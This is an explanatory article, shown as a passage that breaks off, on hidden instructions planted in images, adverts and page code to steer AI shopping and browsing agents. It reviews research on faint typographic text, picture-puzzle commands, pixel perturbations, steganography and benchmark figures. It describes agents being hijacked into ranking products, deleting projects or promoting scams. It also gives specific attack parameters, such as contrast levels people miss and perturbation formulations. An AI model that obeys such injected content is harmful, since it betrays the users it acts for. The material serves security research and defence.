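# Hidden instructions in images and marketing material that AI agents read

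## What hidden instructions are and how an agent comes to read them

A hidden instruction is a command that someone plants in a web page, image or advert for an AI system to read, and that a person looking at the same content would not normally notice. The subject has developed alongside AI agents, which take actions such as clicking, buying or approving on someone's behalf. An agent that shops or browses has to read material written by strangers, some of whom want to influence what it does next. Security researchers treat the problem as a form of prompt injection, a term from 2022 for attacks in which untrusted content steers a language model as if it were part of the model's instructions.

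The front page of an online shop might carry a banner advert showing headphones, a price and the words "Buy now". Along the lower edge, the advertiser could add a line of tiny, pale grey type on white, telling AI shopping assistants to rank these headphones above the rest. A shopper would almost certainly miss that line.

A screenshot agent works only from an image of the rendered page. That image includes the banner and its grey line, provided the line is still legible at the resolution the system uses. A page-code agent works from the page's HTML or from a list of page elements derived from it. For the banner, these contain little more than the address of an image file and any description the advertiser attached for people who cannot see pictures. The agent therefore receives that description, which the shopper never sees, but it doesn't receive the grey line unless it also gets a screenshot.

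Another reader is the AI advert reviewer, a model that an advertising platform uses to check adverts before they run. It typically receives the banner file, the advert's wording and the platform's rules, but not the shop page. An advertiser who wanted to influence it would write a different instruction, one about approving the advert.

Many agents use both screenshots and page code. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests SeeAct, a research agent that first looks at a screenshot and writes down what it should do next. It then searches the page code for the button that matches its description. An instruction in the screenshot can therefore determine the action before the agent consults the code.

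### From image file to model input

Such agents use vision-language models (VLMs). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes VLMs as systems designed to process visual and textual information jointly. The joint processing is important here, and following the banner into the model shows why.

The software first decodes the image file into a grid of pixels, each stored as red, green and blue values. It then usually resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts, which can reveal text that was invisible at full size. Next it cuts the grid into small squares called patches, and a neural network called the visual encoder turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A tokenizer splits the user's request into text tokens, which also become lists of numbers. The software then puts both kinds of token into one sequence, and the model computes its answer from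 the whole sequence. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of models that turn images and language into physical actions, describes one design that interleaves the two kinds of token strictly in the order the words and pictures arrived.

The system does not need optical character recognition (OCR) on this route. OCR is the older kind of software that turns text in an image into machine-readable characters. The model can read the grey line only if the visual tokens preserve enough of the letters' shapes. Because the system can skip OCR, there may be no intermediate transcript for anyone to inspect.

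In an invented but realistic example, a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, makes 4,000 patches. A standard banner of 728 by 90 pixels covers about 260 of them, or 6.5% of the page. The banner's influence on the result need not be small, because of how VLMs combine tokens. They use attention, which gives each token i a relevance score sᵢ and a weight equal to exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens, so the weights always total one. If every patch scores the same, the banner gets 6.5% of the weight. If each banner patch scores four points higher than each patch elsewhere, the banner gets about 79%.

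Dai and colleagues build their attack on this property and offer the argument as an intuition. Real models run many attention calculations in many layers, so the sum above shows only that a small region can dominate. Experiments are needed to test whether an advertiser can make this happen in practice.

### Why the sequence does not settle who gives orders

The sequence now contains the developer's standing instructions, the shopper's request and the advertiser's line of grey text. The shopper, unlike the advertiser, is entitled to direct the agent. What in the sequence marks that difference?

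Developers wrap each stretch of input in markers that assign it a role, such as system, user or tool output. They train models to rank these roles in what researchers call an instruction hierarchy, so that the user's words outrank anything the agent fetched from a web page. But the markers are also part of the input. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely models follow them. They trained small classifiers, which they call role probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical text in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

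The paper also tested text written in the style of a model's private reasoning but wrapped in the markers for user input. The probes still registered it as the model's own reasoning at 85% and as user text at 2%. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These experiments used text, not pictures, but they are relevant to the banner because an agent can give a command a user's authority when it sounds like a user, whatever its label.

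Telephone networks and databases had the same weakness, but engineers found fixes. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes telephone networks in which control signals and voices shared a line, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The programmer can specify in advance which part of a query is data, and the database engine will never execute that part. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models can't separate data from instructions in this way because they only predict the next token. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete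 fix.

The way a command reaches a model does affect how the model responds. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six VLMs pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one typed as text and the other written in an image. When only one instruction was present, the models followed it almost every time in either form. When the two conflicted, every model favoured the typed one, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 up to about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers think this happens because developers teach models to obey almost entirely with typed examples, while pictures appear in training as things to describe. In support of this, they found that the gap was largely absent in models that had not yet had instruction training, and that it shrank when they trained models on harmless instructions in images.

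This should give the shopper some comfort, but how much depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also planted commands in documents and compared typed documents with pictures of the same documents. Switching to pictures cut successful attacks from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grey line on the banner also need not contradict the shopper's request. Someone who asks for good headphones hasn't said how to rank them, so a line about ranking looks more like the test with a single instruction than the test with conflicting instructions.

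Training specifically for images is at an early stage. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to vision-language models and notes that earlier work on it dealt largely with text-only models. The failures it lists include mistaking visual content for an authoritative instruction.

### Telling an injection from a jailbreak, a sales pitch and a lie

The grey line is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in content that the model reads while working, rather than typed by its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to a recruiter's AI system but hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it.

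In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker and is trying to get the model past its own safety rules, whereas in an indirect injection that person is usually the victim. Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction between chat jailbreaks, which come through user messages, and agent hijacking, which comes through web pages and other fetched material. The wording can be identical in both, so the distinction depends on who put it there.

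Persuasion is harder to separate, because "Buy now" is also grammatically a command. But it is addressed to whoever is shopping and leaves the decision to them. A competent agent can note that the seller wants a sale and keep comparing prices. The grey line depends on the agent treating a stranger's words as directions for how to do its job. An agent that buys the headphones because a button said to has shopped badly, but it hasn't been the victim of an injection. People draw this distinction from the text and its apparent purpose, but nothing in the token sequence marks it for the model, which is part of why agents get it wrong.

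A false product claim misleads an agent about the facts. If the banner advertises forty hours of battery life and the headphones last only twelve, the agent may recommend them while following its user's instructions correctly. In *Prismata*, a proposed defence for web agents, Villa and Tan (2026) put fake reviews in this category and leave them out of scope. They regard such reviews as a platform moderation problem that existed long before agents.

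Two borderline adverts show how these definitions apply. In the first, the headphone maker states in legible small print that AI assistants should list this model first. This is an indirect prompt injection, because it directs the agent's conduct and does not come from the user. But calling it hidden is a stretch, and a detector that looks for invisible text could reasonably let it through. The second advert has a clean picture, but the page code behind it contains a long description that no shopper sees, full of phrases such as "the industry standard" and "the reviewers' favourite". This text is concealed persuasion, and also a lie if the reviewers never said any such thing. It gives no order, however, so a detector that looks for commands could reasonably let it through.

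### Who controls which part of a page

Several parties write the content of a single shop page. Villa and Tan sort this content by origin into developer material (from the site owner), hosted-party material (from the merchant), external material (from the advertiser) and user material (from the commenter).

| Party | What it usually supplies | What it usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Layout, menus, buttons, checkout | The user's request, the agent's own instructions |
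| Merchant on a marketplace | Product titles, descriptions, photographs | Site buttons, other merchants' listings |
| Advertiser | The image or code inside an advert slot | Anything outside the slot |
| Commenter | Reviews, posts, a display name | Other people's posts, the layout |

The right-hand column matters when judging any claimed attack. A dishonest site owner hardly needs prompt injection, since whoever controls the checkout form can simply collect the card numbers entered there. The realistic threat comes from the lower three rows, where a stranger legitimately controls a small part of an honest site. Dai and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, an advertiser or merchant who can replace the picture in one bounded region but cannot change the site's buttons, the page code or the agent's prompt.

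Browsers already enforce these boundaries for program code. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a malicious script to run on somebody else's website. Developers learned to guard against this by cleaning up user input and putting adverts in sandboxed frames, which keep an advert's code from reaching the surrounding page. Villa and Tan call the agent version cross-site prompting and point out that the old protections do not carry over, because an agent can still read an advert whose code is sandboxed.

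The page code does preserve some evidence of who wrote what. On more than 1,500 heavily visited sites, Villa and Tan traced the chain of nested elements that leads down to each button, link or form field. Only 1.2% of the more than 90,000 pieces of outsiders' content they sampled lay on such a chain. The code therefore mostly separates site owners' controls from outsiders' content, and labels such as a "Reviews" heading often mark where that content begins. A screenshot loses this structure, so the banner and the checkout button are both just patches of pixels. *Prismata* works only on text.

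### Two gaps in which to hide

To be hidden, an instruction has to reach the model and escape the person, and there are two places where that can happen.

One gap is within the image, between what people notice and what a model extracts. The grey line exploits it in the simplest way, with a typographic injection, which is an instruction written as text inside an image and made faint or small enough for people to overlook. An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to the pixels that alters the model's output without adding readable text. Computing one is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has access to the model's internals, as Dai and colleagues assume. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

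The other gap is between the rendered page and its code. The code contains a lot of text that browsers never display, including programmers' comments, descriptions for screen readers and text styled to be invisible. A server can also try to recognise agents and send them a different page from the one people get, which is called cloaking.

Which gap is dangerous depends on the agent. An agent that reads only code is not exposed to the pale grey line, and one that sees only screenshots will miss an invisible comment in the code. Developers give agents both code and screenshots because the combination makes them better at using websites, but it also exposes them to both kinds of hidden instruction.

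### "AI Agent Traps" and the 86% figure

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to classify these attacks. It defines a trap as web or media content built to manipulate an AI agent that reads it, and sorts traps into six classes by what they attack: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the dynamics among many agents, or the human who oversees it. The likely motives it lists include covert product endorsement, which is the closest to the banner case.

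Hidden instructions belong mainly to the class aimed at perception, which the authors call content injection traps. They name four types:

- web-standard obfuscation, which hides commands in page code or styling;
- dynamic cloaking, which adds the trap only when the visitor appears to be an agent;
- steganographic payloads, which conceal instructions in the data of an image or other media file;
- syntactic masking, which uses the syntax of formatting languages such as Markdown or LaTeX as cover.

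In the paper's textbook example of steganography, a message replaces the least significant bits of each pixel's colour. A program can extract that message, but a VLM does not ordinarily decode such bits, and resizing the image would tend to scramble them. The perturbations that the paper also classes as steganographic are a more plausible danger, because attackers compute them to act on the model directly.

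The neighbouring class, semantic manipulation traps, corrupts an agent's reasoning without overt commands, for instance through loaded wording. The second awkward advert fits both classes, because it hides its text, as content injection does, but uses praise to sway the agent, as semantic manipulation does. Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes overlap. They also describe the multi-agent and human-overseer classes as more theoretical than the rest, a caution that publicity left out. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Even if that is true, a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work once, under conditions the researchers chose.

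*WASP*, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, tests web agents against prompt injection. Its abstract states that attacks "partially succeed" in up to 86% of cases. Franklin and colleagues cite this figure, which includes attacks that did not fully succeed.

The benchmark gave agents small chores on working copies of a software-development site and a discussion forum, with instructions planted in posts and comments. The attacker's goals included deleting a project and changing the user's email address. Each agent faced 84 cases, each scored in two ways. For partial success, another language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted the agent from its chore. For complete success, a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

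The 86% figure comes from a single set-up, in which OpenAI's o1 model read pages as a text list of elements. The injections diverted it in 72 of the 84 cases, and it completed the attacker's goal in 14, or about 17%, the highest completion rate in the main results. The injections diverted screenshot-based agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 in 50 to 58% of cases, and these agents completed the attacker's goal in 2 to 6%. Diverted agents often clicked on irrelevant things while trying to carry out the attack. Such mistakes were never much of a safeguard, and they should become less of one as agents become more competent. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better both at ignoring injections and at carrying them out, so neither the diversion rates nor the completion rates are a good guide to current products.

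Half of the cases behind the 86% used plain text that any visitor to the page could have read, and the other half put part of the instruction in a link's address, so the figure does not measure the effect of hiding instructions either. Franklin and colleagues accurately report the figure as partial, but they place it among their evidence for commands concealed in page code. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on social engineering against web agents, omits the qualification and gives "attack success rates between 16% and 86%". An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the injected goal was reached, as the given study defines it, but the paper repeats the percentage without that definition.

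In the same passage, *AI Agent Traps* cites a smaller number that is a closer match for hidden code. In 2025, Verma and Yadav put instructions into non-visible parts of 280 static web pages and found that the instructions altered the models' summaries in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. The study counted a changed summary as a success, and no purchase, click or approval was involved.

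## Laboratory tests on single images

Verma and Yadav hid their instructions in page code. To study instructions inside pictures, researchers mostly use a simpler test. They give a model one image, sometimes with a question, and check whether the answer does what an attacker would want. Because the model doesn't have to browse a page, click anything or complete a longer task, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the size of the letters. Many of these tests used models released before 2025, so their results show that a technique has worked but are a poor guide to how often it would work on a current model.

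### The grey line in numbers

Web designers have a standard measure of how strongly text stands out, called the contrast ratio. It comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set out how to make sites usable for people with disabilities. The calculation starts from a colour's relative luminance, which is 1 for white and 0 for black. For a grey with brightness level v on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the formula (for all but the darkest greys) is:

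L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The contrast ratio then compares the lighter colour with the darker one:

ratio = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

If the pale line on the headphone banner is grey 250 on white 255, the grey's luminance is about 0.956 and the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 1.006, or about 1.04 to 1. Ratios range from 1 to 1 for identical colours to 21 to 1 for black on white. The guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, which on a white background rules out any grey paler than about 118.

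The ratio is meant for judging whether people can read text comfortably, not whether they would notice it. Someone who searched closely for a 1.04 line on a good screen might find it, but a shopper who isn't looking almost certainly won't. The model receives the same five-level difference as numbers, and only tests can show whether it can recognize letters in them.

### Faint text in photographs

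Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote instructions into everyday photographs and sent the images to GPT-4-turbo, a pre-2025 OpenAI model. Each instruction told the model to output a fixed string instead of describing the photograph, and a trial succeeded if the model did so. The team started with easily visible, bright purple letters. The twelve wordings they tried succeeded in 73 to 100% of trials.

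The researchers then made the letters smaller. At the largest of five small sizes, the eight best wordings together succeeded in 38% of 800 queries. They succeeded in 10% at two thirds of that size and never at one third. The letters were still bright purple, so the drop was due to size alone.

The team made the text faint by giving the letters a colour close to the background's and brightening it slightly. Blending every pixel of the text with the pixel behind it hid the text best, but the attack then succeeded at most 10% of the time. Matching each letter's colour to its own patch of background raised this to as much as 25%. The attack succeeded most often, in 41% of trials, when the whole text had one colour, 20 levels brighter than the average of the area behind it. This is probably because a letter in one flat colour keeps a continuous outline, which it loses when its colour varies with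 the background.

Adding a phrase that listed the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them also raised the success rate, from 41% to 64% with the same colour and brightening. The abstract gives 64% as the main result. Without the extra brightening, the same text succeeded 18% of the time.

The test conditions made the attack easier in some ways. The photograph was the model's only input, so no typed request conflicted with the hidden instruction, unlike in the conflict tests of *Render Before Reading*. The software also drew the faint letters as large as the chosen area allowed, so the 64% figure does not apply to text that is both faint and tiny.

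A difference of twenty levels is also larger than it sounds. In an example from Nagaraja and colleagues, it gives a contrast ratio of about 1.33 to 1 on a dark patch of a photograph. At five levels, the gap between grey 250 and white, the letter-by-letter method failed every time when the text was in one area, but succeeded 12 to 20% of the time when the text was spread over several areas.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, came closer to the banner's conditions by strictly limiting how far any pixel could change. He asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model from 2024, to pick the breed of the animal in each of 500 cat and dog photographs from four options. It chose correctly 91% of the time. He then added faint text to the photographs telling the model to name a particular wrong breed.

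The model named the planted breed in up to 38% of cases with a limit of 8 levels, which on white would give a contrast of about 1.07 to 1. With limits of 16 and 32 levels, the figures were up to 65% and 77%. The user had typed a question, but the hidden text offered an answer to it instead of a rival task. A line telling an agent how to rank headphones would work in much the same way.

In Zhu's tests, medium-sized letters worked best at the strictest limit. Smaller ones were harder for the model to read, and larger ones needed a bigger area of uniform colour than most photographs have. The smallest letters reached only 25% even at the loosest limit. Repeating the text in several places helped, but going from four copies to eight added little or nothing.

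Before the main experiment, Zhu put plainly visible commands on a photograph of a tiger and tested a range of models on the image. All the models could report the text, but only the largest followed the commands. The smaller models' weakness at following instructions protected them. Current commercial models have to follow instructions well to be useful, so they lack that protection.

### When letters become readable to a model

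Researchers at the networking company Cisco tested more recent models in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026). They tried 1,000 harmful requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, all from late 2025, and on the older GPT-4o. Each request appeared in black letters on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, accompanied by a typed instruction telling the model to follow the image.

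This was a jailbreak, since the person typing wanted the harmful answer and nothing was hidden. The team also switched off the cloud provider's guardrails for the three commercial models. A second model judged each response and counted any information useful to a wrongdoer as a success, even when it came with warnings. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a shopping agent would obey a banner. The effect of letter size is still informative, because a model has to be able to read a command to follow it.

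| Letter size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text instead | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The attack success rate rose steeply as text size increased to about 10 pixels, then levelled off. Most people can read 10-pixel black text on an ordinary screen if they look at it, so an attacker who relies on small size alone has only a narrow range of sizes that a model can read but people are likely to miss. Low contrast probably gives the attacker a wider range to choose from.

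GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often with requests sent as images than with typed ones. This is partly because 23% of the requests used GCG, a method that adds computer-generated strings that look like gibberish. GPT-4o complied with 76% of these requests when they were typed and 5% when they were images. But Claude's rate also fell for ordinary jailbreak wordings, from 43% to 21%.

The team then tested 20-pixel text in degraded images. Heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for Claude and Mistral and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3% in the paper's table, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. Halving the contrast made little difference, but the letters still differed from the background by more than a hundred brightness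 levels, compared with five for the grey line.

Small differences in these results mean little because the paper gives two sets of rates for plain 20-pixel text. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the two rates are 48.2% and 43.4%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, with little computing, which images would work. They used embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a list of numbers so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. For each request, they measured the distance between the list for the image and the list for the same words as typed text. Across the twelve letter sizes, shorter distances went with higher success rates (correlations between −0.71 and −0.93).

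I expect much of that result comes from the two smallest text sizes, which the models could barely read. As the text grew from 10 to 28 pixels, the distance in one embedding model kept shrinking, from 1.19 to 1.09, but the attack's success rate against Claude fell from 21.6% to 18.0%. The distance seems to be a better predictor of whether a model can read the text than of whether it will comply.

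### Placement and the missing viewers

Researchers have studied placement much less than size or contrast. Nagaraja and colleagues report that text worked better towards the top right and the bottom middle of a photograph, but they give no figures. Both they and Zhu used software to look for areas of even colour, where faint letters keep their shape. Adverts often have large areas of plain background, so an advertiser could easily find one. An advertiser can also design the picture around the text, which neither study accounted for.

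There is even less evidence on what people notice. Nagaraja and colleagues call their text nearly invisible, and Zhu calls his "really hard to notice", but neither showed the pictures to a group of viewers. Both relied instead on numerical limits or measures of distortion. A change of eight levels might be easy to see on a plain wall but impossible to see in grass, even though the same limit applies to both. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what people would miss, though they do provide decent evidence that old models could read the text.

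### Commands made of pictures

An image can convey an instruction without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a post by staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, describes commands written as rebuses, puzzles in which pictures stand for words. A model read pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe as "print hello world" and wrote the program. In another demonstration, pictures of a cat and a document stood for the Unix command "cat", which displays a file's contents. Another sequence of pictures led a model to delete a file.

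NVIDIA explains this partly by early fusion, a design that Meta's Llama 4 uses. Such a model combines pictures and words from its first layer onwards, so a patch showing a stop sign ends up with numbers close to those for the word "stop". NVIDIA's post also gives some support to a simpler explanation, that the model may have solved an image puzzle and then acted on the answer. One model's displayed reasoning included a step called "Deciphering image puzzles", and developers train their models to be good at such puzzles.

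The post gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so it shows only that such commands can work. Whether they work would also depend a good deal on the user's request, since asking a model to work out what some pictures mean encourages it to solve the puzzle.

I think instructions drawn as pictures are a minor risk for shopping agents and a larger one for agents that can run commands on a computer. "Delete this file" is easier to draw than "rank these headphones above the others". Shop pages are also full of small pictures of bins, printers and trolleys, and an agent that treated them as instructions would be useless for ordinary browsing. The method would appeal to attackers mainly because a filter looking for suspicious words would find none.

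### Changes computed pixel by pixel

A computed change to an image needs neither words nor symbols. Call the original image x, the user's typed request p, the model M and the attacker's preferred answer y\*. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise loss(M(p, x + δ), y\*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The loss is a number that gets smaller as the model's answer gets closer to y\*. The limit ε keeps the picture looking roughly the same. If ε is 8/255, no red, green or blue value can change by more than 8 levels. Zhu put the same limit on his faint text.

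*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) calls attacks of this form, which change the image but not the typed request, "cross-modal" and distinguishes them from attacks that alter both. An advertiser is normally limited to cross-modal attacks.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. Software with access to the model's internals can work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would reduce the loss. It changes each value slightly in that direction, brings any that have passed the limit back within it, and repeats.

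Earlier attacks of this kind often forced the model to produce one fixed sentence, which is useless against a shopper who asks about battery life and gets an unrelated slogan. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted the model to answer the question properly but with a slant the attacker chose. For each of 15 images, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with that slant. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to compute the pixel changes, then tested whether the changes also worked on the rest.

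In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the drop could affect investors' confidence. LLaVA produced a warning about declining performance from the original chart, but an altered copy led it to describe the fall as a possible opportunity to buy at a lower price.

The team tested three open models that are now outdated, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The share of positive answers rose from 18% to 44% on MiniGPT-4, from 13% to 41% on LLaVA and from 11% to 43% on InstructBLIP. A negative slant was harder to produce. The share of negative answers rose from 3% to 5% on LLaVA and fell on InstructBLIP. Another model rated about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious.

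Other images made the models promote a cryptocurrency scheme in 33 to 51% of answers, or add a link in 22 to 31%. Typing an instruction to do the same worked less well on all three models. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had weakened the models' ability to follow typed instructions, and that the altered pixels avoided this problem. They compare the pixels to a soft prompt, which is a set of numbers that steers a language model without corresponding to any words.

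A seller could publish a product photograph that makes shopping assistants praise the product whatever the customer asks. The advert would contain no false claim and no text for a reviewer to find.

The results also show several obstacles to doing this in practice:

- **Visibility.** Halving the limit from 32 to 16 levels cut MiniGPT-4's positive answers from 44% to 26%.
- **Compression.** Saving the image as a JPEG, as many websites do with uploads, brought the rate down to 23%, close to the 18% for untouched images. A version with a visible patch kept its effect, at 52%, but people could see the patch.
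- **Access to the model.** Changes computed on one version of MiniGPT-4 also worked on four other open models. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, positive answers fell from 28% to 23%.

The last of these results is even weaker for the attacker than it looks, because the team tried ten versions of each change and reported the best. Zhu found something similar. He lacked the computing power to fit pixel changes to his 72-billion-parameter model, so he fitted them to a smaller model from the same family. With a limit of 32 levels, these changes made the large model name the planted breed in 5 to 13% of cases, compared with 77% for faint text. Text would therefore have worked far better for an attacker without access to the target model.

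Attackers also rarely have access to every pixel of an image. According to a separate post by NVIDIA, researchers therefore developed adversarial patches, which limit the computed change to one region and can be easier to see. The *MIRAGE* attack by Dai and colleagues applies this idea to web pages.

### Making unreadable text work again

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) started with images of written requests that had failed because the letters were tiny, blurred or turned sideways. They then computed small pixel changes that reduced the embedding distance, the measure used in the earlier study, between each image and its text. They computed these changes on freely available embedding models, without access to the models they were attacking.

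According to Cisco's blog post *Reading Between the Pixels*, computed changes to the images raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with heavily blurred requests from 0% to 28% across 50 requests. They raised GPT-4o's compliance with requests rotated by 90 degrees from 0% to 16%. This is better evidence than either study above that such changes can carry over to commercial models.

With 6-pixel text, the changes cut the number of images GPT-4o failed to read from 35 of 50 to 10. But the attacker gained only one success, because the model's safety training led it to refuse many of the requests it could now read, and refusals rose from 10 to 28. With rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, which suggests that the changes also weakened the model's tendency to refuse, separately from making the text easier to read.

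I would treat the exact gains with some caution. The researchers chose requests whose spoiled images had already failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, which is why the starting rates are zero. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so a few of those images might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. But that could hardly explain the large fall in reading failures.

Cisco also says that the changes did not make the text easier for people to read. If so, an attacker could send a model an instruction that neither a human reviewer nor OCR software would recognize as text. However, the blog doesn't describe any test with human viewers, and the user in these experiments again asked the model to follow the instructions in the image.

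### Messages in the lowest bits

Textbook steganography hides a message in the last bit of each colour value. A value of 200 is 11001000 in binary, and changing the last bit gives 201, a difference nobody can see.

Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, claims that vision-language models can decode hidden messages by accident. He hid instructions in images by three methods and tested them on eight models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them now superseded. He reports an overall success rate of 24.3%, with different rates for each method: 18.9% for text hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values, 22.7% for text hidden in the frequency patterns that JPEG files use, and 31.8% for text hidden by a purpose-built neural network.

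The first difficulty is that resizing can erase the hidden bits. For example, four neighbouring values of 200, 203, 198 and 207 have the last bits 0, 1, 0 and 1. Shrinking the image to half its width and height replaces them with a single value, roughly their average of 202, whose last bit is 0. The model's own resizing step can do this even when the attacker's file arrives intact.

JPEG compression is just as destructive. It describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which mostly erases changes of a single level. Yet Pathade reports that 67% of attacks survived JPEG compression and 63% survived a rotation of three degrees, which recalculates almost every pixel. He does not break these figures down by method. The frequency method allows for JPEG's rounding, so its hidden data could plausibly survive compression. I can't see how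 data in the lowest bits would survive either process at close to these rates.

Even if the bits reached the model, its training gives no reason to expect it to decode them. The visual encoder learned to produce numbers that help describe what is in a picture. Whether a patch of sky has the value 200 or 201 makes no difference to the description, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the last bit, let alone for assembling bits into letters.

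Pathade's method makes the message even harder for a model to recover, because a secret key that the model doesn't have determines which pixels hold it. The neural method has a similar problem, because it relies on a specially trained decoder that the target model doesn't contain. Pathade presents accidental decoding as a hypothesis. He shows mathematically that altered patches can influence a model's calculations, but this is true of any change to an image and doesn't explain how the model would recover a particular sentence.

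Some of his other results are hard to believe. He reports that visible text written over an image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, less than half the rate for text hidden in the lowest bits. That would mean models read scrambled bits better than printed letters. Nagaraja and colleagues succeeded at least 73% of the time with visible text on a model of similar age.

This is the only study here that tested human viewers. Participants identified the altered images 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4 to 57.0%. Pathade says that this does not differ significantly from guessing, with a p-value of 0.089. But that p-value is inconsistent with the confidence interval, which excludes 50% and implies a p-value of about 0.003. Participants were therefore slightly better than chance at spotting the changes.

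The scoring may be part of the explanation. Pathade used keyword matching and text similarity to decide whether a hidden instruction had influenced an answer, and his lowest grade of success was a "subtle influence". A slight change to an image can change a model's wording for many reasons. A convincing test would hide the same instruction under two different keys, or alter the same number of bits at random, and check whether the model obeys only when there is a real message to decode. Until someone does that, I would not count this study as evidence that models can read commands in the lowest bits.

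### From one image to an agent at work

These experiments leave out much of what happens when an agent shops. In a blog post about Cisco's first study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues name adverts, pop-ups and web pages as places where browser agents could encounter planted text, but the study itself used black letters on a white square. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether their images could influence an agent's actions.

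Image size alone could change the results a great deal. If an agent's software shrinks a screenshot to half its width and height before the model sees it, 12-pixel letters become 6-pixel letters. In Cisco's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 18.8% at 12 pixels to 1.2% at 6, and Mistral's fell from 75.5% to 15.0%. An instruction that works well as a separate image file could become unreadable as part of a page.

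An attack on an agent may also need several steps to succeed. GPT-4-turbo only had to output a string, and LLaVA-NeXT only had to name the wrong dog. An agent might have to find a product, put it in the basket and confirm the order. The attack can fail at any of these steps, as most attacks did in the *WASP* benchmark.

An agent may see the same banner many times. If an instruction has a 5% chance of working at each viewing, and the viewings are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 viewings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real viewings are probably not independent, because a model that ignores a banner once is likely to ignore it again. To find out how much repeated viewing raises the risk, researchers have to put the banner on a page and test an agent on shopping tasks there.

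## Experiments with adverts and product images on web pages

Several research teams have tested attacks on web pages in which the attacker controls only what an advertiser or merchant normally supplies, such as a banner or a product photograph. The teams make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Some allow only black-box attacks, which are the usual option against a commercial assistant, while others allow white-box attacks, which are possible when the agent runs on a model that anyone can download. The teams also define success differently, from a model naming the wrong place to click to an agent completing the wrong purchase.

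### Adverts with a false close button

In *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an advertiser who can't inspect or query the agent, doesn't know what the user has asked for, and can supply only text, pictures and a link. The researchers modelled their adverts on the formats of Google AdSense, a service that places adverts on other people's websites, and inserted them into test pages as the pages loaded.

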